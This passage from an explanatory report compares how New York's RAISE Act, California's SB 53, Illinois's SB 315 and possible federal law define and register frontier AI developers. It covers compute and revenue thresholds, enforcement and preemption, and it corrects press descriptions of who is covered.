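New York's rules could still decide close cases, such as whether operations repeated after a failed run count towards the total. SB 53 gives no California agency a general power to interpret its definitions, so a court or the Legislature would have to decide such cases there. The two states could then count the same training run differently under identical wording, even though Hochul copied California's text to make the laws consistent. Rules on counting would also partly address her complaint, in a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, that the original bill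 imposed duties "without adequate specificity".

### Registration in New York

The office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT. Hochul announced its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 10 November, DIGIT opened an online portal where large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. Smaller frontier developers do not have to register, so the register will not show which developers are in the lower tier.

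Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. Those are reasonable examples, but they did not come from an official list. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published two days after the launch, notes that neither the law nor the state's announcement names any company it covers. Chip Dispatch also describes large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which omits the compute test. Without that test, thousands of ordinary businesses would have to register.

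A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 enters the upper tier on 1 January 2027, the day registration is due. Its accountants probably won't have closed the books by then, so it would be wise to register early.

Each company decides for itself whether it meets the definition. The state can take action against one that wrongly fails to register, but a spokesperson would not give TechCrunch any details of how, according to Chip Dispatch. On 17 November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The unit may find it fairly easy to establish a company's revenue, but without access to the company's records, it would be harder to prove that the company used more than 10^26 operations to train a particular model.

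Hochul also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and state capital funding, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could give New York some of the technical expertise that the trade groups thought California's attorney general lacked.

New York may soon require more of the companies it covers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits by state-licensed auditors, closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, and possible limits on their computing power. If these became law, a mistake about who is covered would have serious consequences, as it would have under SB 1047.

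### Illinois and federal law

Illinois has become the third state with a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch describes the law's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits, which California and New York both dropped from their bills. That comparison covers duties, so it does not show that Illinois copied the trigger. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act also had similar duties but treated fine-tuned and distilled models quite differently.

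In late November 2026, David Sacks argued that a federal threshold of 10^25 operations, then under discussion, was far too low. If Congress adopted that threshold without overriding state law, a company whose largest training run took 5 × 10^25 operations would have duties under federal law but not under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

Congress could also displace the state triggers through preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to limit state regulation of AI by putting states' federal broadband money at risk, according to Government Technology, a magazine about public-sector technology. That gives states a reason to repeal or weaken their laws, but a law stays in force until the state changes it, Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. New York was still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in November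 2026, almost a year after the order.

How much of a state law a federal statute would displace depends on the statute's wording. SB 53 gives way to federal law only "to the extent that it is preempted", and its other provisions survive if a court strikes one down. A federal law that took over only incident reporting would leave California's framework and whistleblower rules in place, with the same two tiers. A federal law that barred states from regulating frontier developers at all would leave the triggers with no effect.

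Both states have also prepared for federal rules that do not override their own. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard for reporting incidents if it is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow that standard instead. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's office has a similar power. Neither arrangement changes who is covered. In California, a developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it still violates state law.

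SB 53 preempts any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot impose its own safety plan on a company above the threshold. Read literally, the clause does not stop the city from regulating a company below the threshold, because that company is not a frontier developer.
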